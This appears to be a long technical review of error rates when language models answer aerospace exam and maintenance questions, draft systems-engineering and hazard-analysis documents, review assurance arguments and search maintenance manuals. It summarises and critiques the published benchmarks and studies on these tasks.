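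A model's training data may also have included the questions, which researchers call contamination. Pre-Flight has been in a public collection of tests, with its answers, since March 2025, and users had downloaded it more than 11,000 times by June 2026. Brooker and Hughes cannot rule out contamination, so they are withholding a harder set of questions. Newer models' training data is more likely to include the public set, so some of the eight-point gain since March 2025 may come from memorization of the test.

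### Facts about particular aircraft and processes

Mechanics mostly need facts about one type of aircraft, and scores on such facts are lower. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) includes 7,969 multiple-choice questions on civil aviation maintenance. Of these, 6,974 are divided into twelve groups by aircraft type and, for the larger airliners, by trade (mechanical systems or avionics). The other 995 cover general maintenance subjects and come from open online sources. A typical question asks where a DC power control component is located and gives four options, including the left electronics bay and the space under the cabin floor.

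The models date from September 2024 to July 2025, so they are mostly older than the leaders on Pre-Flight. The best was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct of July 2025, with 68.87%. Kimi-K2, another Chinese model, had 65.66% and Claude Opus 4 had 63.81%. The oldest model in the test, Qwen2.5-32B of September 2024, was not far behind at 61.20%. The aircraft type made a larger difference than the choice of model:

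| Questions about | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, mechanical | 82.45% | 69.47% |
| Boeing 737 Next Generation, mechanical | 76.25% | 64.64% |
| Boeing 767, mechanical | 65.36% | 64.71% |
| Gulfstream IV | 59.50% | 66.61% |
| Hawker 800XP | 54.39% | 57.76% |

No model reached 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. A likely reason is that far more people write about the A320 and the 737, so facts about them recur more often in training text. That would fit the birthday result by Kalai and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the questions on some aircraft may be harder. Either way, a repair organisation that tests an assistant on A320 questions and then uses it on business jets could badly misjudge its reliability. The ranking of the two models in the table also reverses for the business jets.

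Scores on one CAMB task also look better than they are. The model must decide whether a description matches an entry in the fault isolation manual, which mechanics use to trace a symptom to its cause. Scores ranged from 41.64% to 86.92%, but Zhang and colleagues built three mismatched pairs for every matching one, so a program that always answered "no match" would score 75%. Only five of the 13 model configurations scored higher than that.

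Of these multiple-choice tests, the one on manufacturing knowledge had the lowest top score. In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese aircraft manufacturer Chengdu Aircraft Industrial, had a Gemini model write 2,480 questions and tested 11 models on them. The best model got 50.75% right. The results were published at the start of 2025, so the ranking of models is out of date. A language model also produced the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may be correct.

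There is some evidence that this worry is justified. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and In-Context Prompted Large Language Models in Aircraft Engineering*, by the aircraft engineers Silva, Marsh and colleagues, reviewed a sample from a different set, of 27,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated from accident reports. It found that the questions were unlike those a design team would ask and that the answers varied in quality. Pre-Flight contained faulty answer keys even though experts wrote it. The manufacturing set's 2,480 machine-written questions probably contain more, though nobody has published a count.

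### Recall and reasoning

*Aerospace Engineering Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Coder, Coder and Maughmer, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Gemini on more than factual recall. The study drew 104 multiple-choice questions at random from two Pennsylvania State University professors' undergraduate exams in aerodynamics and aeronautics, then dropped four that contained images. To the professors' knowledge, the questions had never appeared online, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. In January 2025, ChatGPT-4 answered 69% of the remaining 100 correctly and Gemini 63%.

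They also sorted the questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks tasks by the mental work they demand. On questions that required only remembering, ChatGPT-4 scored 86.5% and Gemini 75.7%. On those that required understanding, the scores were 66.7% and 61.9%. Both models got half of the "apply" questions right and none of the "analyse" questions.

That apparently steep decline is based partly on small groups, with 18 "apply" questions and only three "analyse" questions. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three wrong one time in eight. Coder and colleagues report that the decline is statistically significant for both models (p = 0.002 for ChatGPT-4 and p = 0.03 for Gemini, where p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the level made no difference). Without the three "analyse" questions, the same test gives p values of about 0.014 and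 0.15, respectively. The evidence for a decline is then still fairly good for ChatGPT-4, but Gemini's results could be due to chance.

Gemini wrongly answered a question about the downwash, the downward flow that a wing induces, when the load is uniform along the span. It said the downwash is always constant, but in this case it is greatest at the wingtips. Downwash is constant under an elliptical load, which dominates textbook treatments because it gives the least drag. Coder and colleagues take the error as a sign of pattern matching, in which the model reproduced a correct statement about a similar problem. An assistant might similarly quote a correct procedure for the wrong serial number.

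More recent tests show a smaller gap between recall and reasoning. Brooker and Hughes classify 60.3% of the Pre-Flight questions as requiring reasoning, and the models they tested failed 30.1% of these, compared with 25.9% of the recall questions. The two studies distinguish recall from reasoning differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the sharp drop in performance at higher levels in January 2025 shouldn't be assumed for current models. Coder and colleagues expected their results to become outdated.

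Letting Qwen3-235B reason step by step before answering did not improve its score on CAMB's maintenance questions. The tables by Zhang and colleagues list 62.21% with reasoning and 63.84% without. Their text gives the second figure as 62.04%, but neither version shows a real difference. This suggests that reasoning is not the main obstacle in maintenance. Zhang and colleagues suspect gaps in knowledge, which is plausible because a model cannot work out by reasoning alone which bay a designer put a component in.

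### Answers in the model's own words

Free-text questions are closer to drafting work than multiple-choice questions are, but their error rates depend on the grading rule. CAMB includes 202 open questions on maintenance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with a reference and gave two points if it covered the core content, one if it covered part and none otherwise. The best model scored 61.88 out of 100. Claude Opus 4 scored 44.80, compared with 63.81% on the multiple-choice questions.

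Under this rule, an answer loses points for what it leaves out but not for false additions. An answer that names the right valve and then gives an invented torque for it could earn full marks. Like the multiple-choice score, this score is therefore not a hallucination rate, although the two miss different errors.

Another 50 CAMB questions come from real troubleshooting cases on the 737 and A320. The model reads what mechanics have found and replaced so far and must propose the next most probable causes. In one case, the radar showed storms in clear weather, and the crew complained again after mechanics had replaced four components. Human graders compared the proposals with the causes in the case record. Scores ranged from 26 to 58 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real fault often permits more than one valid line of reasoning, so some proposals that lost points may have been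 reasonable.

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which covers many engineering fields, reports a far more favourable result for the leading models. Less than 1% of their answers failed, meaning they scored 2 or less, compared with more than 10% for two small models with seven and eight billion parameters. Aerospace was consistently among the hardest fields, and design questions were the hardest type. For GPT-5, though, the best and worst fields differed by only 0.23 points. An answer that is sound apart from one wrong figure may well score above 2, even though that figure is what matters on a task card. The result of less than 1% therefore does not contradict GPT-5.5's 17.3% on Pre-Flight.

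Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Requirements Question Answering*, compiled 6,696 question-and-answer pairs on aerospace software requirements and tested five open models. The pairs came from industrial software, books and research papers, and included tables and formulas. The models' performance was limited, and the researchers sorted the hallucinations into four types. Retrieval helped considerably on text-based tasks. In a user study, the assistant was most useful to junior engineers, who presumably also have the least experience to help them catch a wrong answer.

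For a test by Silva and colleagues, four engineers wrote 80 questions on passages from NASA reports, accident investigations and patents. Half of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the right response is to give none. Most tests leave out such questions. Silva and colleagues consider it harmful in design work for a tool to attempt an answer anyway. In one question, the passages describe a small gap through which a jet of air passes over a wing, and the engineer asks where the gap is (between the slat and the main wing).

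The study compared three ways of using a model. In plain prompting, the model receives the passage, the question and an instruction to use only the passage. In-context prompting adds two worked examples, one with an answer and one marked "unanswerable". In the retrieval version, a search step must first find the passage among all those in the test. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, all from early 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

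Worked examples raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 10 percent on average, with most of the gain on the unanswerable questions. Retrieval did about as well as giving the model the right passage, and better when the answer required two passages. This is encouraging, but the search covered only the passages of one small test, and a company archive with several revisions of each manual would be harder to search. Silva and colleagues call their results indicative because the test had few questions.

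The models had trouble leaving questions unanswered. Often they gave an answer from the passage that was close but wrong. At other times they gave a sensible answer that was not in the passage, apparently drawn from training, although the instructions forbade this. Such an answer may be true, but an engineer who believes it comes from the company's own test report is mistaken about the evidence for it, and will discover this only by opening the report.

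### From a test score to a drafted document

A test score is an unreliable input to the formula for errors left after review. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 17.3% of the Pre-Flight questions. At that rate, a document of 400 statements would contain about 69 errors before review, which is almost certainly too many for an ordinary document. Exam writers pick points on which people differ, while much of a real document consists of definitions, headings and routine sentences that a model rarely gets wrong. For a table of component locations on a Hawker 800XP, however, 17.3% could be too low.

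Knowledge scores also poorly predict performance on tasks with several steps. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested six models on 1,200 four-option questions from flight manuals and US regulations, and on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The models answered between 74.4% and 89.2% of the questions correctly, but their success rates on the procedures ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar knowledge scores, but Qwen3.5-397B succeeded less than half as often on the procedures. Other tests that go beyond exam knowledge include ALUE, which the US research organisation MITRE (2025) introduced with the FAA, and *PilotBench* (2026), which has models predict an aircraft's path.

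It is even harder to get from a score to the risk of an accident. Liu and colleagues try to convey the stakes with the example of a titanium fastener, in which they cite standards and calculate a product that they call "risk". The clauses and thresholds in the example are unconfirmed, and an engineer should look them up before relying on any of them. The product has a more basic problem. Aircraft safety assessments express a failure rate as failures per flight hour. The share of exam questions that a model gets wrong has no unit, and multiplying it by a severity score or another percentage doesn't give it one. For a wrong material value in a draft, the average failure rate would be something like

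failures per flight hour = P(wrong value in draft) × (1 − detection rate) × P(wrong value weakens the part) × failure rate of the weakened part

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the draft is wrong half the time, reviewers catch 90% of the errors, one uncaught error in five weakens the part, and a weakened part fails once in 100,000 flight hours. The failure rate is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.00001, or one failure in ten million flight hours. The exam is relevant only to the first factor, and it does not measure that factor, because the fastener depends on a single value and the exam score is an average over 2,480 questions. The other three factors have to come from studies of reviewers, stress analysis and service records.

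Question sets are more useful for deciding where to check. The results on US regulations and business jets are good reasons to compare every statement a model makes on those subjects with its source, whichever model it is. A company can also write a question set from its own manuals, keep it unpublished, include some unanswerable questions and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the model. With 50 questions, though, a score of 80% has a standard error of almost six points, so the company would notice a large drop but could easily miss a decline from 80% to 75%.

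## Error rates in drafted engineering and safety documents

Researchers have estimated error rates more directly by asking experts to assess systems-engineering documents, hazard analyses and, to a lesser extent, assurance arguments drafted by models. The share of output judged wrong ranges from almost none to more than a third. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experts assessed and what they compared it with.

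### Systems-engineering documents

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, had three general-purpose models write parts of the documents that systems engineers use in a defence project, before design begins, to state what a new vehicle must achieve. They compared the results with expert text about Bulldog, an unmanned ground vehicle that teachers at the US Defense Acquisition University invented for their courses. Military aircraft projects begin with the same kinds of document.

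The researchers cut the Bulldog documents into 52 pieces of one or two paragraphs. They told each model that it was a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience, described the vehicle and three of its missions, and asked for one piece at a time, such as the target for unit cost with a brief rationale. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude each wrote all 52 pieces three times: once from requests that gave little direction, once from requests that said more about the content, and once from requests that also fixed the length to match the expert's text.

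A program called MAUVE then compared the models' texts with the experts'. It turns each set of texts into a statistical distribution and scores the similarity of the two distributions from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). No model scored above 0.0003 with the two vaguer sets of requests. When the length was fixed, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99.

The jump in score reflects how MAUVE works more than the quality of the drafts. The last change to the requests concerned only length, so the engineering can hardly have improved much, yet the score went from one extreme to the other. MAUVE compares whole sets of texts and doesn't check whether any sentence is true. A sentence that prices a vehicle at $383 million has almost the same words and structure as one that prices it at $0.6 million. MAUVE also needs at least 50 texts, and preferably well over 100, so 52 is barely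 enough.

Topcu and colleagues therefore closely read Claude's highest-scoring set of answers. Two people coded the answers independently, a third combined their findings, and the team then looked for counterexamples. The coders knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. The team found three recurring faults.

Claude often set requirements too early. It was drafting a capability description, which should state needs and leave the solution open. In more than half of 35 such answers, the models wrote binding "shall" requirements without support. For an "environmental" attribute, Claude required the vehicle to work between −20 and +60 °C, and in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather". It gave no source for the temperatures and no limits for the other conditions. The expert text instead requires compliance with environmental law and treaties. The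 error was partly due to the request, since "environmental" can mean either, and Topcu and colleagues concede that it was vague. The temperature range could still pass every later check, like the 50-millisecond requirement in the earlier example.

Claude also gave numbers with no basis. It set the maximum unit cost at $383 million, more than an F-35 fighter costs, while the experts set it at $0.6 million. It put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, while the experts put it at $3,500 million. By Claude's figures, buying and running the entire fleet would cost about a fifteenth of the price of one vehicle. Both answers looked professional and even specified which year's dollars they used. Anyone who reads the two together will see the conflict, but reviewers of a long document often read different chapters and may miss it.

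The instructions made such inventions more likely because they required specific values, supplied no cost data and banned phrases such as "as an AI language model", which chatbots of the time often used to begin a refusal. An engineer who explicitly allows the answer "no basis for an estimate" may get fewer invented figures, though the study didn't test this.

The remaining fault was over-specification. For logistics, the experts required the vehicle to be available at least 80% of the time. Claude wrote that it must operate for 96 hours without replenishment, although nothing in the mission descriptions called for that. For force protection, the experts required a better than 95% chance of detecting a mine. Claude wrote that the vehicle must "mitigate loss of all protected items", including losses from natural disasters and disease, which no test could confirm. The 96-hour requirement is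 the harder of the two to catch because it sounds reasonable and contradicts nothing else in the document. A reviewer has no particular reason to remove it, and the designers then have to add fuel or batteries to meet it.

Claude followed the required format, summarised the missions competently and, when asked about transport, named suitable cargo aircraft and helicopters. The researchers considered these suggestions a useful prompt for designers. Newer models have replaced all three models in the study, and Topcu and colleagues expected the newer ones to do much better. The study used a single benchmark and gives no overall error rate. But its warning about similarity scores still applies to newer models, because those scores don't measure factual accuracy.

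### Hazard analysis with STPA

Hazard analyses are easier to grade because an expert can judge most of their items one by one. Most of the tests use STPA, the method that Tetteh and colleagues applied to their own drafting tool. Nancy Leveson developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based on the observation that many accidents happen when components that are all working as designed interact unsafely.

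STPA works from losses and hazards to the commands that could cause them. For an aircraft's wheel brakes, the analyst draws a diagram of the crew, the brake computer and the brakes, showing the commands passed down and the feedback returned. One "unsafe control action" is that the automatic brake controller gives no brake command during an emergency landing. The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how this could happen, such as a sensor wrongly indicating that the aircraft is still in the air.

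Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions, because each command can be unsafe in four ways, and 320 loss scenarios. Language models are appealing for this work because filling in hundreds of similar entries is tedious and a tired analyst may skip some.

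### ChatGPT and the water heater

The first tests, in 2023, used early versions of ChatGPT. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) chose a deliberately simple system, a water heater, and made it more complex in two stages by adding valves and a heat exchanger. They asked ChatGPT 78 questions of the form "could the controller switching the heater on too early make the water hotter than 90 °C?" Both researchers then marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

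For the simplest water heater, 11% of the words were incorrect. The share rose to 17% for the middle version and 36% for the most complex one, while the share of useful text fell from 49% to 28%. Diemert and Weber found the increase in errors statistically significant, but their test treats each word as a separate observation, although they usually marked whole sentences. Their p-values therefore understate the uncertainty. Still, such a large increase between versions of a water heater is a bad sign for aircraft, which are more complex.

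Some of ChatGPT's correct answers came with wrong reasons. For example, it correctly said that opening the inflow valve too early could not overheat the water, but added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. It does, because the incoming water is usually cooler. An analyst who accepted that reason might later dismiss a real hazard, such as the valve closing while the heater is on. However, Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's reasons, even wrong ones, made them think harder about the system and gave them ideas that were not in the answers, a benefit that a count of correct words does not measure.

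Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with published human analyses of a car's emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT on its own proved too unreliable, but the researchers thought that repeated exchanges between an analyst and ChatGPT might do better than experts alone. Instructions tailored to STPA made its answers more relevant but less comprehensive. This is a problem because an engineer can't tell from a list of relevant items which others are missing.

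### The wheel brakes in 2025

By 2025 the reported scores were much higher. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o an image of the control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA sorted the results into the categories Diemert and Weber had used.

| Study and system | What the experts marked | Correct and useful | Correct, not useful | Incorrect |
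|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber, simplest heater | Words | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Diemert and Weber, most complex heater | Words | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, wheel brakes | Unsafe control actions | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues, wheel brakes | Loss scenarios | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The rows don't show a clear trend, because the studies graded different things. One wrong word makes a whole unsafe control action wrong but barely changes a word-level score. The 78% is also based on only 50 items, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

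The 98% figure is more doubtful. The hazard list came from a teaching handbook and included hazards of systems unrelated to wheel brakes, such as satellites. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 loss scenarios to these hazards, including one in which a satellite communication error prevents data collection. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, even though the study defines an item as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system. Applying that definition strictly leaves only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) as useful.

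Several of the published scenarios about the aircraft are thin as well. In one, a structural failure of the wing leads to loss of airframe integrity, which restates the hazard without explaining it. GPT-4o also linked an unsafe control action, the brake computer's failure to engage the automatic brakes, to the hazard of flying too close to another aircraft, when the natural hazard would have been leaving the runway. A reviewer who read only the sentence would approve it, and the mistake would appear later, when somebody traced a safety requirement back to its hazard.

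Errors in the reference handbook made GPT-4o look worse in one part of the study. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked it which of 75 pairs of hazards and losses belong together and compared its answers with the handbook's. It found every link in the handbook but added others, and for a radiation therapy machine only half of its proposed links matched. Some of the extra links were right. For instance, the handbook does not link the needless irradiation of a bystander to physical injury, and it plainly should. As with Pre-Flight's answer key, a disagreement between the model and the reference is a reason to check both.

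These percentages cover only the items that the models wrote, not the hazards they missed, because nobody drew up a complete list for comparison. The wheel-brake test couldn't have revealed omissions anyway, because GPT-4o produced the 50 items requested, regardless of how many the system needed. Tetteh and colleagues obtained lists of such different lengths from five models that omissions could outnumber false statements in some drafts.

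### Scenarios from aviation incident reports

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's collection of confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. The analyst names an outcome, such as the crew diverting to another airport. The tool then proposes contributing factors, such as icing and a communication breakdown, and a short narrative that connects them.

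The researchers first counted invalid outputs, meaning those with the wrong format, missing fields, values the database doesn't allow or the wrong outcome. They tested three small open models in four set-ups each, and the share of invalid outputs ranged from 4% to 98%. Training the models further on past reports usually increased it. The set-up they chose as the best overall, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with three example reports in its instructions, produced invalid outputs 13% of the time. Software can catch nearly all of these failures, so they waste time but pose little danger.

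Whether the valid scenarios made sense is a harder matter. Mascia and colleagues measured realism as similarity to the closest real report among about 2,000 that they had set aside. For the contributing factors they used the Jaccard distance,

distance = 1 − (factors in both) / (factors in either)

so a scenario with factors A, B and C has a distance of 0.5 from a report with factors B, C and D. The chosen set-up averaged 0.54, about as good as specialised search algorithms that write no text. An average over valid outputs can mislead, though. The lowest distance of all, 0.44, came from a set-up that produced only five valid scenarios in 200 attempts.

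Like MAUVE, this measure gives higher scores to scenarios that resemble known incidents, so a copy of an old incident scores very well even though it adds little. Safety analysts hope to find plausible combinations of factors that have never happened, but these score badly. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't recognise a plausible event beyond the known reports. In an improved version, a search algorithm chooses the factors and the model only writes the story. This removes the invalid outputs, but the study had no safety expert judge whether the stories are coherent, so its 13% figure is not an error rate for their content.

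### Risk ratings in real industrial analyses

The best test of a hazard analysis against expert judgement comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 anonymised cases from companies' own hazard analyses. All concern a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, in varying traffic, weather and speed. Certified safety engineers wrote the analyses, and two more engineers reviewed each case. The two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, although reviewers agree more easily when both start from an existing answer.

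ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, requires each hazardous event to be rated for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could still avoid harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a class from A to D, with D the most demanding, or into QM, for which ordinary quality management suffices. Aircraft engineers use different categories, but they also classify each failure by severity, which affects how rigorously they must develop the system. A language model's mistake in the rating would therefore affect later work in either industry.

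Nine models, including GPT-5.5, rated 1,000 of the cases, with three worked examples to guide them. Wu and colleagues report the results mainly as macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the model's assignments to that class that are right, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that the model finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.261 and put 41.5% of the cases in the right class. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few fixed rules based on such things as the difference in speed and the type of road. These rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. On controllability alone, they beat 13 of the 18.

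The direction of the errors matters more than their number. When the models answered directly, they rated 14.9% of the cases in classes A to C as QM, which would have removed the special safety requirements from those cases. When they reasoned step by step first, the share rose to 41.0%. For class C, the most serious in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the highest accuracy in the test, 53.3%, came from a Qwen model that reasoned step by step. The data are skewed towards QM, so a model can get more cases right by choosing QM more often, while missing more of the dangerous ones. A company that judged its tool by accuracy alone could therefore choose instructions that make the tool underrate more hazards.

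Models also overrated hazards. In one case, a car was already slowing with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could easily cope and assigned class B. The model rated severity and exposure correctly but treated the situation as almost uncontrollable, which gave class D. Overrating a hazard is safe but expensive, and a team that sees it often may start to discount the tool's warnings.

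Wu and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that models write plausible hazard descriptions and fail mainly at the ratings. Another model graded the descriptions from 0 to 1, and its grades agreed well with those of engineers on a sample of 180. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but their best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.200. In one example, the model described a collision on a straight urban road, while the engineers had specified a downhill road and a gap of 33 metres. The model had no evident basis for writing "straight", but the published summary of the scenario mentions the gap and not the slope, so the model may have lost some points for details it never received.

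### What would count as evidence for assurance arguments

An assurance argument draws together the hazard analysis, the design and the test results. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for scientific evidence that language models can help to write or criticise such arguments. They found 14 works, including four preprints and two theses. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, and six proposed using them to find "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument or its conclusion. Four proposed translating parts of an argument into a formal notation. Only eight of the 14 described a study of how well the idea worked.

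Four works quizzed the models. One group asked how many kinds of element a standard argument diagram contains. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals on the internet, so a model can reproduce them without being able to build a sound argument. They also consider it a fallacy to treat the description of a thing as the thing itself. A student who knows every rule of the notation may still use a test of the brake lights to support a claim about braking distance.

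Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and "completely identified more than half" of those on the human list. Graydon and Lehman object that the models may have been repeating the examples, which came from papers older than the models' training data. They also object that the arguments were small academic exercises that omit most of what the aviation standards require. Some studies marked models down for producing the wrong number of defeaters, although nobody knows the right number. Others compared models or prompts with one another, often against the same human examples, so they have the same weaknesses. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any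 field.

Graydon and Lehman's deeper objection is that drafting with a model changes the engineer's task. An engineer who has to find evidence for a claim may discover that there isn't any, and so learn something about the design. If a model writes the paragraph, the engineer supervises instead of investigating, and nobody knows how well people do this kind of supervision. Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the difficult part of the work, so automating the typing may save little and may tempt engineers to cut the thinking short.

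They derive 14 open questions from this:

- Some concern the effect of the tools on the system's design, on the oversight of that design, on the assessment of arguments and on the total cost of certification.
- Others concern the text: whether the argument and its wording stay readable, whether its form is familiar to readers, whether it follows best practice, goes into the right depth and cites evidence well.
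- The rest ask whether engineers would still notice counterevidence and counterarguments, look for more evidence when they need it, and recognise when a system's peculiarities call for a different kind of evidence.

Testing a model alone can answer few of these questions. Graydon and Lehman want experiments with people that compare models against inexpensive alternatives as well, such as giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

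The criticism shows that the case for these tools is unproven, but it doesn't show that they do harm. The claim that automation would weaken engineers' thinking also needs testing. But the objections to replication checks apply well to hazard analysis. The wheel-brake example comes from a 2018 handbook that GPT-4o may have seen in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues admit. Wu and colleagues avoided both problems by using confidential industrial records, and their models did badly. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap in results to familiarity alone. The car data are now public, so future models' high scores on them will be harder to interpret.

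### Models as reviewers

One response to the shortage of careful reviewers is to have a model review the documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and that human reviewers faced with this much material may resort to checking the presentation. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, then gave four models these rules and had them review arguments from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also hallucinated, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

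This meets part of Graydon and Lehman's concern. A model that criticises an argument leaves the writing, and the thinking that goes with it, to the engineer. A false criticism also does less harm than a false claim, because the engineer can check it and reject it. But the study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which don't measure the proportion of flaws the model detected. A review could score well on all three by describing minor flaws and still miss the most important one. None of the arguments came from aerospace.

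The effect on the human reviewer is also unknown and could cancel the benefit. In the earlier calculation, a draft contained 8 errors, and an engineer who found 90% of them left 0.8. Suppose a model reviews the draft first and gets half of the errors corrected. If the engineer still finds 90% of the other four, 0.4 remain. If the engineer trusts the model's review and finds only 80%, 0.8 remain, the same as without the model. An equally careful engineer could also drop to 80% if the model mostly catches the easy errors. A company that dropped the engineer's check altogether would be relying on the model without verifying its output, and DO-330 calls for qualifying tools used that way.

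An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would plant known flaws, including omitted hazards, in an unpublished safety argument for a real aircraft system and ask qualified engineers to review it. Half of the engineers would also receive a language model's review. Comparing how many flaws each group found, and how long each took, would show whether the model's help outweighed any loss of attention among the engineers who used it.

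## Error rates of assistants that answer from maintenance manuals and regulations

An assistant that searches the manual for which bay of a Hawker 800XP holds a component, rather than relying on memory, must find the right page and report it correctly. The error rates of such assistants are hard to establish because researchers test them on different manuals and with different measures. *STELLA* (2026), which builds a search test from NASA technical reports, notes that aerospace has no well-established benchmark for checking which document and evidence a system used for an answer.

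### From the manual to the answer

The software first splits the manual into passages short enough to search. Splitting it every 500 words can separate a warning from the step it applies to, and so can splitting it at page boundaries. For *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, that stores each page of the maintenance manual as a separate image. The instructions for installing one avionics unit begin on page 333 of the file, and a caution about the installation appears on page 336, after two figures. When the researchers asked for the caution, the search returned page 333 and four pages from elsewhere in the manual that mention the unit, but not page 336.

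Text extraction often separates a table's cells from their footnotes. If a footnote restricts a torque value to dry threads, the assistant may give the same value for oiled ones. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, describe an assistant for EASA's rules on drone operations that relies on manual preparation to avoid this problem. They split the rules by hand into one passage for each article or item of guidance, so that each rule stays with its conditions. ChatGPT rewrites each table as prose, and a person then links the result to the surrounding sections. They leave figures out, which is reasonable for regulations but would make a maintenance assistant useless for many jobs. If ChatGPT changes a threshold while rewriting a table and nobody notices, the error becomes part of the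 reference text, and every answer that quotes it will look well sourced.

To search the passages, most systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If q is the embedding of the question and v that of a passage, then

similarity = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

which is the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 for the same direction. Immordino and colleagues combine this with a keyword search. They also repeat each passage's title before computing its embedding, because users often ask in terms of section titles.

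Such a search is likely to have trouble with pages that differ only in a detail. In the earlier hydraulic pump example, the procedures for the old and new pumps might share nearly all their words, so they would score about the same despite listing different serial numbers. Similarly, if last month's revision changed a single torque value, the old page matches the question as well as the new one does. It is safer to remove superseded pages and pages for other serial numbers before the search begins.

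Many systems then rank the results with a slower model that compares each passage directly with the question. Ranking can't recover a passage the search missed. Only the top few passages, often five, go to the language model, but some jobs need far more. Ha and colleagues cite an FAA report in which work on one connector of the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 other documents.

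Finally, the language model writes the answer. It may copy a number wrongly, drop a step, merge two procedures or add something it learned in training.

### Search errors and writing errors

The share of right answers depends on both the search and the writing:

right answers = r × w + (1 − r) × g

Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, w is the share of those that the model then answers correctly, and g is the share it answers correctly without the passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 93%, w is 95% and g is zero. The technician then gets about 88 right answers per 100 questions, and 7 of the 12 failures occur because the search missed the passage. If the model answers those 7 questions anyway, nearly 12 answers in 100 mislead the technician. If it reports that it found nothing, the technician opens the manual, and only about 5 answers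 in 100 are misleading.

Ha and colleagues asked the Cessna assistant how to remove the VHF radio antenna. The instructions are on page 337 of the manual, but the search returned five other pages, including page 338, which has a drawing of the antenna installation. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that writes the answers, still produced a five-step procedure from the drawings, with figure references. Its first step is to disconnect the cable. In the manual, the first step is to turn off the master switch, which the answer never mentions, and the mechanic disconnects the cable last, after removing four screws and pulling the antenna away from the fuselage. The only hint of a problem is the answer's opening phrase, which attributes the steps to "figures and diagrams".

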